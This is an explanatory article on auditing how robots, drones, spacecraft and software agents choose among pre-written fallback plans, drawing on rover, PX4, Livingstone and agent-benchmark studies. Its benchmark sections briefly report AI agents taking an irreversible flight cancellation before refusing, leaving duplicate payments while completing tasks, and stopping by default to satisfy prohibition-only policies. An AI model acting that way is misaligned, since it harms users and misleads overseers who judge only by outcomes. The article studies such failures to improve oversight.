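# Auditing an AI agent's runtime choice among pre-specified fallback plans

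## An agent that chooses among fallback plans written in advance

Spacecraft, drones, driverless vehicles and software agents can fail where nobody can step in quickly. Their designers therefore write fallback plans to use when the normal plan fails or can no longer be trusted. Many designers let the system choose among these plans while it is running, rather than fixing in advance which plan follows which failure. Auditing that choice means examining the decision separately from the quality of the plans and the outcome of the mission.

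*Automatic Recovery from Software Failure* (Robertson and Williams, 2006) describes such a decision in a test at MIT, where two all-terrain rovers drove over simulated Martian ground. The rovers had to search an area for science targets with their stereo cameras, driving to vantage points along paths planned in advance from terrain maps. The experimenters then put a large rock in the way. When Rover1 reached its first position, its cameras detected the rock, and the software raised an exception, an internal signal that a step cannot continue. No software change would have let Rover1 see past the rock, so the system replanned and assigned the hidden area to Rover2, which could view it from elsewhere.

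Rover2's vision algorithm then failed because the rock cast a deep shadow over the site. This raised another exception, but this time the plan did not have to change. The programmers had supplied a second vision algorithm that works well in low light. The software switched to it, Rover2 scanned the site, and both rovers finished the revised plan without further trouble. Robertson and Williams offer this one mission as an example and give no success rate, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how reliably.

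### The parts of the decision

The low-light algorithm was a *fallback plan* that programmers wrote before the mission for use when the usual method failed. The *trigger* is the detected event that starts the choice, here the exception from the first algorithm. An *applicability condition* is what must be true for a fallback plan to be usable. *A Model-Based System Supporting Automatic Self-Regeneration of Critical Software* (Robertson and Williams, 2005), a set of slides that accompanied the rover project, contains a simple example. The component that segments colour images has a mode named "Usable", which requires a normal image, and a mode named "TooDark" for a dark one.

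The *selector* is the part of the system that picks one fallback plan at runtime. A system can have a selector that chooses poorly. In *Recipes*, Kaminka's lecture notes on robot behaviour, the programmer specifies the behaviours and a procedure called CHOOSE picks among them during execution. Kaminka remarks that this procedure may be arbitrary, random or much smarter.

Rover1 is a borderline case under these definitions, because the software worked out the new division of labour only after the rock appeared. A designer can still put "replan" on the list of fallbacks. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on large pretrained models, describes one system that picks among retrying, adjusting and replanning. An auditor can check the decision to replan like any other choice on the list, but the resulting plan needs a separate check because nobody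 saw it before deployment.

### Why the choice waits until runtime

If the designers can write the plans, they could also write down which plan goes with which fault. Robertson and Williams accept that programmers do this in tightly constrained settings, hand-coding a handler for each foreseeable failure. They object that the list soon becomes too long to write. Twenty components that can each be working or broken give 1,048,576 combinations, not counting weather, terrain or a software update that no longer fits the rest of the system. The number of sensible responses stays small, so designers write those and leave a selector to match them to faults.

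That division is useful to an auditor because the responses are limited, even though the faults may be open-ended. Qin and colleagues observe that recovery in the robots they surveyed never goes beyond the actions that the system provides. They also note the trade-off between a fixed set of responses, which is simple and predictable, and a planner, which can come up with responses that nobody listed.

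The other reason is that people may be slow to reach or unreachable. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, built a selector for a small research vessel that an operator supervises from shore. They cite experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which an operator can need more than 20 seconds to take control even in simplified scenarios, and surveys on merchant ships that suggest it takes minutes. The vessel has to do something in the meantime. The draft international code for autonomous ships that they worked from required a vessel outside its operating limits to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to override it at any time. Drone software often waits for a human as part of its response. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains that after most failures, the open-source autopilot by default holds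 position for a set delay so that the pilot can notice and intervene. A spacecraft landing on Mars can't wait for a human, because a radio signal takes minutes to reach Earth.

### Four kinds of selector

A fixed priority list is the easiest selector to audit. PX4 ranks its responses by severity, from a warning through holding, returning and landing to stopping the motors and terminating the flight. If several failures trigger at once, the more severe response wins. The choice also depends on which responses are possible. A multicopter that loses its position estimate in autonomous flight tries to return, which needs a valid global position and a home position. If it can't return, it lands, which needs a local position estimate, and if it can't do that either, it descends. Emesent, which makes a mapping system for drones, numbers its failsafes, and the lowest number takes precedence. An auditor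 can read such a rule in full and test it, because the simulator in PX4's *Failsafe Simulation* runs in a browser the same code that the vehicle runs in the air. The auditor also needs the settings of the particular aircraft, because they can determine whether a failsafe triggers at all. One PX4 failsafe sends the drone home when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed for the return. If the software has no estimate of remaining flight time, for instance because the operator never entered the battery's capacity, that failsafe never triggers and no warning appears.

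The rover software instead searches a model of the system. Its designers describe how each component behaves when healthy and when faulty, and the software uses that description to estimate what has failed and which methods still work. Robertson and Williams contrast this with RAPS, an older robot language in which every method has a fixed priority. Their own software ranks methods by a cost that changes with measured performance, so it can respond to the same fault differently on different days without this being an error. An auditor can inspect the model, the cost and the diagnosis, but cannot look up the correct choice in a list. Robertson and Williams name several problems that can arise with the model: undetected faults, incorrect diagnoses, working components blamed for faults, and models that nobody updated after the software changed. They also say that models are easier for people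 to read than program code because they are more abstract.

Sometimes the selector only has to decide whether to hand control to a simple backup. NASA's Mars Science Laboratory carried two flight computers, and Tech Briefs describes Second Chance, the software that engineers wrote for the spare one. Second Chance followed the progress of the main flight software during entry, descent and landing, and would take over and complete the landing if it detected that the main computer had reset. This selection rule is simple, and an auditor can examine the reset detector directly. Most of the work is in checking whether the backup has enough information at handover and can finish the task from whatever state the system is in. Both were hard to achieve with Second Chance because the engineers could not change the main software, which passed the backup only limited information about its execution.

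When the selector is a learned model or a language model, an auditor has no written rule to read. Christensen and colleagues used a model that accepts both images and text, and gave it a camera picture of the harbour with up to 15 numbered paths drawn on it. Ordinary code had already discarded any path that left the water or passed too close to an obstacle. The model returned the number of one path, or zero to hold position, and a few words on what it saw. An auditor can inspect the list of candidates, the filter that produced it, the instructions and the reply, and can give the model the same scene many times and count how often it gives each answer. The auditor can also read the fixed code around the model, which in this system held position and notified the operator after a timeout or a malformed reply. The model's stated reasons are worth keeping but prove little. In *AeroCopilotBench*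 (2026), a test of language-model agents on aircraft emergency procedures, one model left the standby battery off while restoring electrical power, contrary to the pilot's handbook, and explained that switching it off had been part of the procedure for an electrical fire.

### Five questions in place of one

The question "Did the system choose well?" combines five questions that can have different answers: whether the trigger was real, whether the diagnosis was right, whether the choice was allowed, whether the system carried it out, and whether it worked.

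Even when the trigger is real, the diagnosis (the system's estimate of what has failed and how) can be wrong. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) gave a quadrotor a fast detector for anything unlike its earlier flights, and a slower language model to judge whether the anomaly mattered, since many do not. On text descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi, the most accurate model they tried called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. In those false alarms, the anomaly was real but the model misjudged whether it was dangerous.

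A model's skill at describing a hazard can also differ from its skill at choosing a response. Christensen and colleagues had another language model grade how well each candidate model described the hazard, its implications and a sensible general response; the best average was 0.87 out of 1. When the models had to pick a specific path, the best of them chose one that human raters found acceptable in 68% of the 40 scenes. The two scores are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly, but the researchers reasonably conclude that picking a path is harder than describing the scene. Some models missed the hazard entirely but still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, so an auditor who looked only at the recommendation would have passed them.

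Whether a choice was allowed depends on a standard stated beforehand, and more than one choice may meet it. Christensen and colleagues had no rulebook for scenes involving divers' flags or burning boats, so they had at least eleven people rate each scene and counted an option as acceptable if at least 60% of them marked it acceptable. Holding position met that standard in only 45% of scenes, so a policy has to specify when it is permitted, as with any other option.

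Sinha and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for treating execution separately from the choice of plan. In 500 simulated scenarios, a language model picked a landing region for a quadrotor, and they compared three planners for flying it there. A planner that began looking for a route only after the alarm reached the chosen region 15% of the time. One that maintained fallback routes but ignored the model's thinking time succeeded 23% of the time. Their own planner, which kept every option reachable while the model was still working, succeeded every time. An audit that scored only arrivals would have attributed the first two planners' failures to the language model.

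Whether the choice worked can depend on when the outcome is measured. In ten scenes with a fire near the vessel, Christensen and colleagues simulated the chosen path and measured the distance to the flames. After 10 seconds the vessel was on average 0.3 metres closer than at the start. After a minute it was on average 3.5 metres further away, though in the worst scene it was still 0.9 metres closer. This is a modest result from a small simulation with a stationary fire, but it shows that an outcome needs a stated measure and a stated time before it can count as evidence.

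### A constructed example: the survey drone

The cases above come from different machines with different rules, so the later sections use one simple, invented example. A drone photographs farmland on a route its operator has approved, and nobody watches it continuously. Partway through a flight, the position readings from its satellite receiver begin to jump. Its designers have given it four fallback plans.

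| Fallback plan | Applicability condition |
|---|---|
| Continue the survey on a backup sensor, a downward camera that tracks movement over the ground | Enough light and ground detail for the camera; position error small enough to stay inside the approved area |
| Return to base | Enough battery for the whole distance plus a reserve; navigation good enough for the whole route |
| Divert to a nearer landing pad | Pad free; enough battery and good enough navigation for the shorter route |
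| Land at once | Ground below clear of people, roads and water; motors and height control working |

Real designs already include part of this choice. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), a drone with a critical fault returns to base if it retains enough navigation and control, and otherwise makes an emergency landing. This rule leaves little room for dispute because it has only two plans and one condition. The invented drone is harder to audit because several of its plans may be usable at once and the right one depends on the diagnosis. For example, a broken receiver and one under radio jamming can produce the same jumping readings, but only the jammed one might recover a few hundred metres away.

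Suppose the receiver has broken, the drone diagnoses this correctly, and the operator's policy requires it to divert to the pad whenever the pad is usable. The pad is usable, but the drone lands at once in an empty field, and the operator collects it undamaged. The trigger was real, the diagnosis was right, the drone carried out its choice and the landing worked, but the policy did not allow that choice. If the drone had diverted to the pad as required and tipped over there in a gust, the third answer would have been yes and the fifth no.

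## Stating which choices are allowed

Someone has to state which choices are acceptable in which situations before the test or the incident. A reviewer who sets the standard afterwards already knows the outcome, which can easily influence the standard. For example, the drone that landed in an empty field violated its operator's written policy. Without that policy, a reviewer would have had little evidence except the undamaged drone, and would probably have approved the landing.

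*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) proposes an unusually explicit way to write such a standard. The paper is about software agents that have to resume work after an interruption, but most of the scheme also applies to vehicles.

### The permitted set

In the running example, an agent edits a document. It saves version A, which passes its checks and is approved. It then tries an exploratory edit and saves the result as version B, which fails a required check. A tool call then fails, and the agent has to recover. Starting over would repeat the approved work in A, while restoring the newest version would bring back B. If A's approval still applies and the policy allows a retry, the agent can resume from A.

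The contract divides this decision into sets. Let $C$ be the candidate starting points, meaning every saved state that the agent could restore. Let $S$ be the members of $C$ that the current evidence and the policy support. For each starting point $b$ in $S$, let $V(b)$ be the actions that the policy allows from there, such as retrying or replanning. The allowed ways to continue are then pairs of a starting point $b$ and an action $r$:

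$$P = \{(b, r) : b \in S \text{ and } r \in V(b)\}$$

Withholding, which means halting or handing over to a person instead of continuing automatically, needs permission as well. Let $W$ be the forms of withholding that the policy allows in the situation. The permitted set $D$ contains everything in $P$ and everything in $W$:

$$D = P \cup W$$

A choice is correct if it belongs to $D$. In the full version, each set also depends on the failure, the system's state, the evidence at that moment, and the policy.

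In the document example, $C$ contains A and B, $S$ contains only A, and $V(A)$ contains only "retry". If the policy gives no reason to allow a stop here, $W$ is empty and the only correct choice is to retry from A. If the failed tool call may already have changed something outside the document, a retry might repeat that change. A is still an approved version, but $V(A)$ is then empty and the agent may only stop. The agent must also stop if A's approval has expired, because then $S$ is empty. The saved files are identical in all three cases, so a label such as "safe to restore", attached when the agent saved the file, is not enough to determine which choices are allowed later.

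Using a set of allowed choices also means that an auditor does not have to name a single right answer. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a benchmark of how software agents recover from their own mistakes, also allows for more than one valid action. A program first flagged every change that departed from a reference solution, but the researchers treated these flags only as possible errors, since a different action may be a valid alternative. They reviewed the doubtful ones against the request, the policy and the information available when the agent acted. They did not count a later request from the user as authorization for an earlier action.

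### When a forbidden choice ends well

The definition of $D$ does not include the outcome. Zhang and Liu compare $D$ with the outcome in a four-way table, filled in here with the document example.

| | The final document passes its checks | The final document does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| **The choice was in the permitted set** | The agent resumes from A and finishes the work | The agent rightly stops and leaves the task unfinished, or an allowed retry fails |
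| **The choice was outside it** | The agent resumes from B and later repairs it | The agent resumes from B and the fault remains |

An auditor who looked only at the finished document would miss the forbidden choice at the bottom left and might mark down the correct stop at the top right. Two of Zhang and Liu's four studies, A and C, tested whether a forbidden choice could stay hidden this way.

Study A used scripted tasks in which the software edited a document or transformed a table, then hit an error, repeated itself or stopped making progress. It ran 16 scenarios in four modes each, for 64 runs. One mode restored the newest checkpoint, whatever its status, and another restored the newest checkpoint that the rules allowed as a starting point. In 12 scenarios these were the same checkpoint, and both modes chose it. In the other four, the researchers placed a newer, excluded checkpoint after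 the allowed one. Some of these newer checkpoints had failed validation, and others had passed the structural checks but broken another rule. In all four scenarios, the first mode chose the excluded checkpoint and the second chose the allowed one. All eight runs restored their chosen checkpoint exactly, ran to completion and produced a result that passed the final check.

In two of the 12 ordinary scenarios, the mode that restored the newest checkpoint started from the right place but failed the final check. Its generic follow-up action did not select the scenario's prepared repair for that kind of failure. An auditor therefore has to check the action as well as the starting point, as the pairs in $P$ require.

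Study B measured how much work a checkpoint saves when both restoring modes select the same one. In 18 scenarios and 72 runs, the researchers saved a checkpoint after every successful step and made the software fail at step 2, 4 or 8. Starting again from the beginning took 2, 4 or 8 extra action attempts, while both restoring modes took one wherever the failure occurred. The saving came from having checkpoints, and the stricter selection rule added nothing.

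In Study C, a language model wrote the text and the software restored real files. Each of four short documents contained a phrase, heading, citation or number that had to survive editing. The researchers told the model to rewrite the approved version without the required item, and kept only rewrites that the validator rejected. They collected 20 pairs of an approved and a rejected file, and ran each pair in both modes. In each run, a formatting tool wrote to the file and then appeared to time out, so the software could not tell whether the tool had finished. The mode that restores the newest checkpoint restored the rejected file in all 20 runs, while the other mode restored the approved file in all 20. The model then repaired whichever file it received, and all 40 final files passed.

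The paper is a preprint, and its code was not public when it appeared. The researchers supplied the rules and built each challenge so that the newest checkpoint was forbidden. Selection was deterministic, so a rule that always takes the newest checkpoint was bound to score zero. The final checks in Study C looked for exact strings in one short file, which made repair easy. The studies show that a passing result can hide a forbidden choice, even when the restoration is perfect. They don't estimate how often this happens in practice or test whether the rules were good.

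Dokme and colleagues studied errors that agents had made during ordinary attempts at benchmark tasks, not planted ones. They restored the situation just after each error and had various models continue from there. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, models completed the task in 84 of these continuations, but the original error was still in place in 40 of them. In some cases a duplicate payment remained. Checking only for task completion would have missed these errors. Only open-weight models ran these tasks, and the study measured whether the agent undid an error, not whether it picked an allowed fallback plan.

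The benchmark also labeled in advance whether each error could be fixed. Of 129 errors, the researchers demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that 15 had none, and marked the remaining 57 as unknown. An auditor needs the same labels, because an agent can't be blamed for missing an option that did not exist. A demonstrated fix shows only that an option existed, and the agent may have lacked the information to find it.

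### Requiring the system to continue

An agent can satisfy a policy that consists only of prohibitions by doing nothing. *Rules of the Road* (2020), which sets out a driving protocol with mathematical guarantees, acknowledges that its safety guarantee would hold if every car stopped forever. The protocol therefore also needs a proof of *liveness*, meaning that every car eventually reaches its destination. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) expresses the problem in logic. The simplest policy that guarantees safety is "false". No behaviour satisfies it, so every behaviour that satisfies it is trivially safe. Requiring proof that some behaviour can satisfy the policy excludes "false", but a policy under which no car ever moves could still pass. Excluding that policy too requires further conditions, which the designers have to settle from experience or simulation.

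Zhang and Liu deal with this by requiring two kinds of test case. In a grant-required case, $W$ is empty, so any stop is an error. In a withhold-required case, $P$ is empty, so any continuation is an error. Studies A to C never required the software to stop. Only the fourth study included both kinds, with 18 cases testing whether the software continued or stopped as the conditions at the moment of failure required.

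*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks for language-model agents. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a conflicting record, which makes acting right in one and wrong in the other. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts with probability $p$ regardless of the task gets both right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. The benchmark tests whether agents can tell when to carry out a request at all, so the scores don't measure skill at choosing fallback plans, but the same pairing can be used to test any selector.

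The benchmark also shows that a policy has to define what counts as stopping. Some agents cancelled a flight, failed to rebook it, and then told the user so. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent took the irreversible step before refusing. They also fail an agent that silently halts halfway through. To stop correctly in their scheme, an agent must leave the critical action undone and either refuse explicitly or ask for clarification.

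### Three ways to write the policy

The form of a policy determines what an auditor can conclude. Designers can express a policy as a strict ranking of options, a set of permitted options for each situation, or a cost function that gives every option a number.

With a strict ranking, the correct choice is the highest-ranked option whose applicability condition holds. An auditor can call any other choice wrong, and two auditors with the same facts will agree. However, the designers have to rank every pair of options, even those between which they have no real preference, and auditors will then report violations that don't matter to anyone. If every option has a condition that can fail, the ranking may also leave the agent with no allowed choice. PX4's sequence for a lost position avoids this on a multicopter by ending in a descent that needs no position estimate. Operators can still write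 a ranking that makes no sense. For example, PX4 lets them draw a second boundary inside the outer limit of the flight area. Its documentation advises them to give the inner boundary the milder response, but the software does not check this.

With a permitted set, the auditor can say only whether a choice was in the set, not whether it was the best one available. Ties cause no difficulty because every member is equally acceptable. If the set is empty, the policy itself is defective because the system has no correct choice. Zhang and Liu call a policy well formed only if $D$ has at least one member for every event in its scope. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), which keeps a robot's rules in a separate layer outside the agent, similarly requires that the rules not contradict each other and that they cover every registered capability and environment. An auditor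 can check these conditions before looking at any choices.

A cost function always produces an answer, even when every option is bad. An auditor can recompute the costs and confirm that the system chose the lowest-cost option, but this only shows that the choice followed the weights. Suppose a drone's policy adds 10 points to a route's cost for flying over a road and 1 point for each extra minute in the air. The drone will cross the road to save 11 minutes, and the auditor has to ask whether anyone meant to allow that. Options rarely tie exactly, but their costs are often close. If two options cost 10.0 and 10.1, a little sensor noise can reverse their order, so the policy should state the smallest difference that matters.

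A *rulebook* combines features of all three. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea at the self-driving car company nuTonomy and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook ranks rules instead of options, and each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important rule. The designers may leave two rules unranked relative to each other.

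In one of their examples, a car meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths. Path *a* stays blocked behind the obstacle. Path *b* keeps to the lane but passes too close. Paths *c* and *d* leave a proper gap but cross the lane boundary, and *d* is longer. The most important rule is not to be blocked. Keeping to the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle come next, with no ranking between them, and path length comes last. Under this rulebook, *a* is the worst path and *c* is better than *d*, but *b* and *c* are not comparable. An auditor can fault the car for choosing *a* or *d*, but not for choosing *b* or *c*. If the designers later rank lane-keeping above clearance, *b* becomes the only correct choice. If they rank clearance above lane-keeping, *c* becomes the only correct choice.

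Two outcomes tie in a rulebook only when they score the same on every rule. Paths *b* and *c* score differently, so they are not tied, but the policy does not yet specify which difference matters more. An auditor who finds many such cases should report them to the policy's owner as decisions still to be made.

A rulebook still ranks the options when every one of them violates a rule. Censi and colleagues deliberately have no concept of an infeasible outcome, because a moving car has to do something even if every possibility is terrible. For the same reason, they advise against rules that record only pass or fail. A rule against hitting people should measure the energy of the impact, so that a car that can't avoid a collision will at least brake.

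Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, shows how the forms are related. If the designers rank all the rules in a single line, the rulebook becomes a strict priority order. A weighted cost corresponds to treating all the rules as equally important. The same work adapts rulebooks to choices that a system makes before it knows what will happen. The original version judges an outcome after the event, including how other road users moved. In the newer version, the score of a planned path on a rule is

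$$\max(\rho - \gamma,\ 0)$$

where $\rho$ is the estimated risk of violating the rule, given how others might respond, and $\gamma$ is a threshold that the designers set. Every path with a risk at or below the threshold scores zero, so all such paths count as equally acceptable under that rule. Without a threshold, a tiny difference on the most important rule would always decide the matter, and the lower rules would almost never count.

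The newer version is more useful for judging a choice because it depends on what the system could estimate at the time. It also lets the auditor explain the result. If a rejected path would have been better than the chosen one on some rule, a correct choice must have been better on another rule that is not lower in priority, and the auditor can name that rule.

For most systems, it makes sense to use a permitted set for hard limits and a ranking or a cost for preferences within that set. The audit can then report separately whether the choice was allowed and whether it was the preferred one, so readers will not mistake a drone's slightly longer route for a safety violation.

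### A policy for the survey drone

The survey drone from the previous section cannot restore an earlier state and can only start from its current situation, so the policy only has to list actions. To withhold, the drone hovers and hands over to the operator. Hovering uses up the battery, so the policy limits it to 60 seconds. The drone reads the table from the top and uses the first row that fits. A plan is "usable" when it meets all its applicability conditions.

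| Situation, as the drone estimates it | Permitted set |
|---|---|
| The cause of the jumping readings is unclear, and the drone can hover steadily with battery to spare | Hover and hand over to the operator; after 60 seconds without a reply, use the rows below |
| The receiver is jammed and the backup camera is usable | Continue on the camera, or return to base if that is usable |
| Any other case in which the landing pad is usable | Divert to the pad |
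| The pad is not usable but returning to base is | Return to base |
| Neither is usable, and the ground below is clear | Land at once |
| No plan is usable, but the motors and height control work | Land on the clearest ground in view |

The first row requires the drone to withhold, and the second requires it to carry on with one of two plans. A selector that always landed would look cautious but violate the first four rows. If the diagnosis is jamming and both plans in the second row are usable, the operator deliberately accepts either, so an auditor should not mark the drone down for ending the survey early.

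The last row keeps the permitted set from being empty. It waives the condition that the ground must be clear of people, roads and water, and requires the least dangerous place instead. If the motors have failed too, the drone has no choice left, so there is nothing to audit.

The table is based on what the drone estimates, so an auditor can apply it once with the drone's diagnosis and again with the true fault. Suppose the receiver is broken, but the drone diagnoses jamming and continues on the camera although the pad is usable. The table allows that choice for jamming, but for a broken receiver it allows only diverting. The selector followed the policy but the diagnosis was wrong, so changing the selection rule would not fix the problem.

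The vague terms in this table need numerical definitions before anyone can test the drone against it. PX4 does this for "enough battery" in its flight-time failsafe, which calculates the time needed to return by including the climb, descent, landing and a margin that the operator can set. The policy also has to specify whether the drone may reverse a choice it has made. PX4 does not cancel a return that this failsafe started, even if the battery estimate improves on the way. If the survey drone's policy doesn't specify this, an auditor cannot tell whether turning back to finish the last field was a violation.

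## Auditing repairs chosen from a model of the system

The survey drone's policy prescribes different fallbacks for a broken receiver and a jammed one, so a selector that follows it perfectly can still choose badly if the diagnosis is wrong. Livingstone, a NASA program for spacecraft, works out both the diagnosis and the repair from a model of the hardware, as the rover software later did for its own components. Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, justify this approach as Robertson and Williams do, on the grounds that the list of possible failures is too long. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, add that conventional flight software keeps the list short with simplifying assumptions, such as only one thing failing at a time, which can make the software brittle or very inefficient.

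Livingstone's designers supply the commands and the spare hardware, and the program chooses a combination of them at runtime. People write the model, the probabilities and the costs in advance, so an auditor can check each separately.

### What the model contains

The model gives each component a set of *modes*, some healthy and some faulty. In Williams and Nayak's example, the driver that operates a valve can be on, off, resettable (it has a fault that a reset can clear) or failed. Each mode has constraints, which are statements that hold while the component is in that mode. For example, the driver passes an "open" command from its input to its output when it is on, and sends nothing when it is off. The model also lists the possible transitions between modes. One is nominal, meaning the component works correctly, and the others are failures, each with a probability. Components share variables,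 so the driver's output is also the valve's input.

Most values in the model are coarse, such as high, normal or low. Williams and Nayak argue that this prevents small modelling errors from causing false diagnoses. The coarseness also limits what the model can predict. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, note that such a model can identify a failed thruster from the direction in which the spacecraft drifts, but can't predict how well the spacecraft would fly without it. Separate software turns the raw sensor data into these coarse values. An auditor has to check that software's thresholds too, because a current just below the limit for "high" reaches Livingstone as "normal".

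### From an unexpected reading to a diagnosis

Williams and Nayak illustrate the method with the main engine system of Cassini, NASA's probe to Saturn. Pressurized helium pushes fuel and oxidizer through a network of valves into either of two engines, and an accelerometer measures the thrust. Suppose the left engine should be firing but the accelerometer shows no thrust.

Livingstone starts from the states it considered possible a moment earlier and the commands that the spacecraft has just sent. It predicts every state that could follow if each component either worked or failed, then discards the predictions that disagree with the sensors. Let $B_i$ be the set of states considered possible at step $i$, and $u_i$ the commands sent. Let $\tau(B_i, u_i)$ be the states that can follow under one combination of working and failing components, $\tau$. Let $F$ be the states that satisfy the model's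 constraints, and $Z_{i+1}$ the states that agree with the new readings. In slightly simplified notation, the new set of possible states is:

$$B_{i+1} = \Big(\bigcup_{\tau} \tau(B_i, u_i)\Big) \cap F \cap Z_{i+1}$$

Williams and Nayak call this step *mode identification*. It can leave several diagnoses. In the engine example, a failed engine, a fuel valve stuck closed and a faulty accelerometer would each explain the missing thrust. Livingstone ranks the explanations with Bayes' rule, where $O$ stands for the readings:

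$$p(\tau \mid O) \propto p(O \mid \tau)\, p(\tau)$$

The prior, $p(\tau)$, is how likely that combination of failures was before the readings arrived. The other factor is how likely the readings would be if those failures had happened. This likelihood is 0 if the failures rule out the readings and 1 if the failures guarantee them. Values in between are hard to estimate, and Williams and Nayak left that problem for further research, so an auditor should ask where the intermediate values came from.

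The program can't test every combination, so it starts with the most likely and works down. When a combination disagrees with the readings, the program records which assumptions conflicted and skips every other combination that includes all of those assumptions. Here the conflicting assumptions might be that the valves are open, the engine is healthy and the accelerometer is healthy. The program would then test only combinations that drop at least one of these.

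Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) defined a simulated spacecraft based on Cassini to test the software. Its 80 components had an average of 3.5 modes each, which could in principle combine in roughly $10^{43}$ ways. In each of seven failure scenarios, Livingstone tested 4 to 16 combinations and finished its diagnosis in under six seconds on a workstation of the time. It usually kept two diagnoses because the spacecraft had too few sensors to tell them apart. Adding sensors adds weight, and Muscettola and colleagues note that sensors are often less reliable than the hardware they measure.

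### From a diagnosis to a repair

In Williams and Nayak's example, a spacecraft's left engine has overheated and failed. The spacecraft still needs thrust, so it must use the right engine, and several combinations of valves would open a path to it. Latch valves can open and close repeatedly, while pyro valves can change state only once and need much more power. The best repair fires the two pyro valves leading to the right engine and opens latch valves for the rest of the path. Firing more pyro valves would also produce thrust, but would use up options that the spacecraft might need later.

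The search for this repair, *mode reconfiguration*, uses the same model. Let $G_i$ be the set of states that achieve the goal, and $\tau_n$ the nominal transition, in which every component responds as it should. The usable commands are:

$$A_i = \{u : \tau_n(B_i, u) \cap F \subseteq G_i\}$$

Livingstone then picks the lowest-cost command in $A_i$. The subset sign means that the command must achieve the goal from every state still considered possible, even the less likely ones. The formula also assumes that nothing new breaks during the repair. Williams and Nayak also require the command to be consistent with the current state. Without this condition, an impossible command would pass the test, because it leads to no states and the empty set is a subset of any goal. The policy "false" was trivially safe in the previous section for the same reason.

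To save time, Livingstone approximates both formulas, so its estimate can include impossible states. Every repair it finds is valid according to the model, but it may miss others. The 1996 version also considered only commands that would achieve the goal in the next step. If Livingstone finds no repair, an auditor should therefore use a slower method to check whether a valid one existed. If one did, the search missed it, and the model may be correct.

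The costs need a separate check because the designers chose them. If they had based valve costs on power alone, the program would still have preferred latch valves, but without accounting for the permanent loss of a pyro valve. Side effects are easier to miss. Bernard and colleagues describe one on Deep Space 1, a NASA probe on which one electronics board controlled the joints that pointed both the engine and the solar panels. Turning the board off and on could clear a communication fault in the engine joint, but it also interrupted control of the panels. A cost that covered only the engine would be too low for this reset because it would omit that interruption.

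### Four simulated faults on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, Livingstone flew on Deep Space 1 as part of the Remote Agent, which also contained a planner and an executive that carried out the plans. When a command did not have the expected effect, the executive requested a repair from Livingstone. If no repair was left to try, the executive put the spacecraft in a standby state and requested a new plan from the planner. An auditor can check the repairs and the replanning separately, and also whether the software moved to replanning too early. Replanning caused a long delay because a new plan took 50 to 90 minutes to produce.

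The experimenters simulated four faults. The table draws on the flight report by Bernard and colleagues and JPL's 1999 press release, *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*.

| Simulated fault | Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's power switch stuck on (17 May) | Switch permanently stuck, after repeated attempts to turn it off | Make a new plan that leaves the camera on and allows for its power use |
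| Electronics unit not working (21 May) | Unit failed but recoverable | Reactivate the unit |
| Sensor giving a false reading (21 May) | Sensor at fault, and the device it measures healthy | None described |
| Thruster stuck off (21 May) | One of a particular pair of thruster valves stuck closed | Switch to a control mode that uses other thrusters |

In the thruster case, Livingstone couldn't determine which of the two valves had stuck, but changing the control mode would work either way. An auditor who insisted on one correct diagnosis would have marked this as a failure, although the repair was right.

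The camera test was less demanding than it looks, because a wrong decision to keep trying the repair could not have harmed the camera. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the mission team asked them not to turn the camera off because of possible thermal effects, so they kept the simulated fault active throughout the test to guarantee that the software could not turn it off. The test still showed that the software could give up on a repair and replan.

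The experimenters simulated all four faults by feeding the software false readings that matched each one. This tested the software's reasoning and commands, but not whether a thruster that actually stuck would produce the readings the model predicts. The team reported that the experiment met 100% of its validation objectives. Each objective was to demonstrate a capability, such as detecting and repairing a failure, so one success was enough to meet it. Four simulated faults are weak evidence of how often the software would choose correctly.

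Two real problems also occurred, both from outside the hardware model. On 18 May, the Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine as planned. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for the other because the programmers had left out a safeguard on shared data. The fault had never appeared in thousands of runs on the ground, but formal analysis can find this kind of error, as the next section explains. Livingstone's model covered switches, valves, sensors and other spacecraft equipment but not the executive, so none of its possible diagnoses could have described the fault. The team stopped the test and wrote a correction, but the mission managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. Two days later they let the uncorrected software run a new six-hour scenario, with a contingency procedure in case the fault returned.

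During that scenario, a message confirming a change in the ion engine's state never reached the Remote Agent. According to Nayak and colleagues, the software correctly stopped the engine's startup sequence because it had no confirmation. But its model of the engine no longer matched the engine's actual state. Bernard and colleagues say that the designers knew the software was vulnerable to lost messages, and that resending the readings periodically would have prevented the problem. The mismatch was harmless. An auditor should record when each reading last arrived as well as its value, because a choice can be correct for the readings the selector had even when those readings are out of date.

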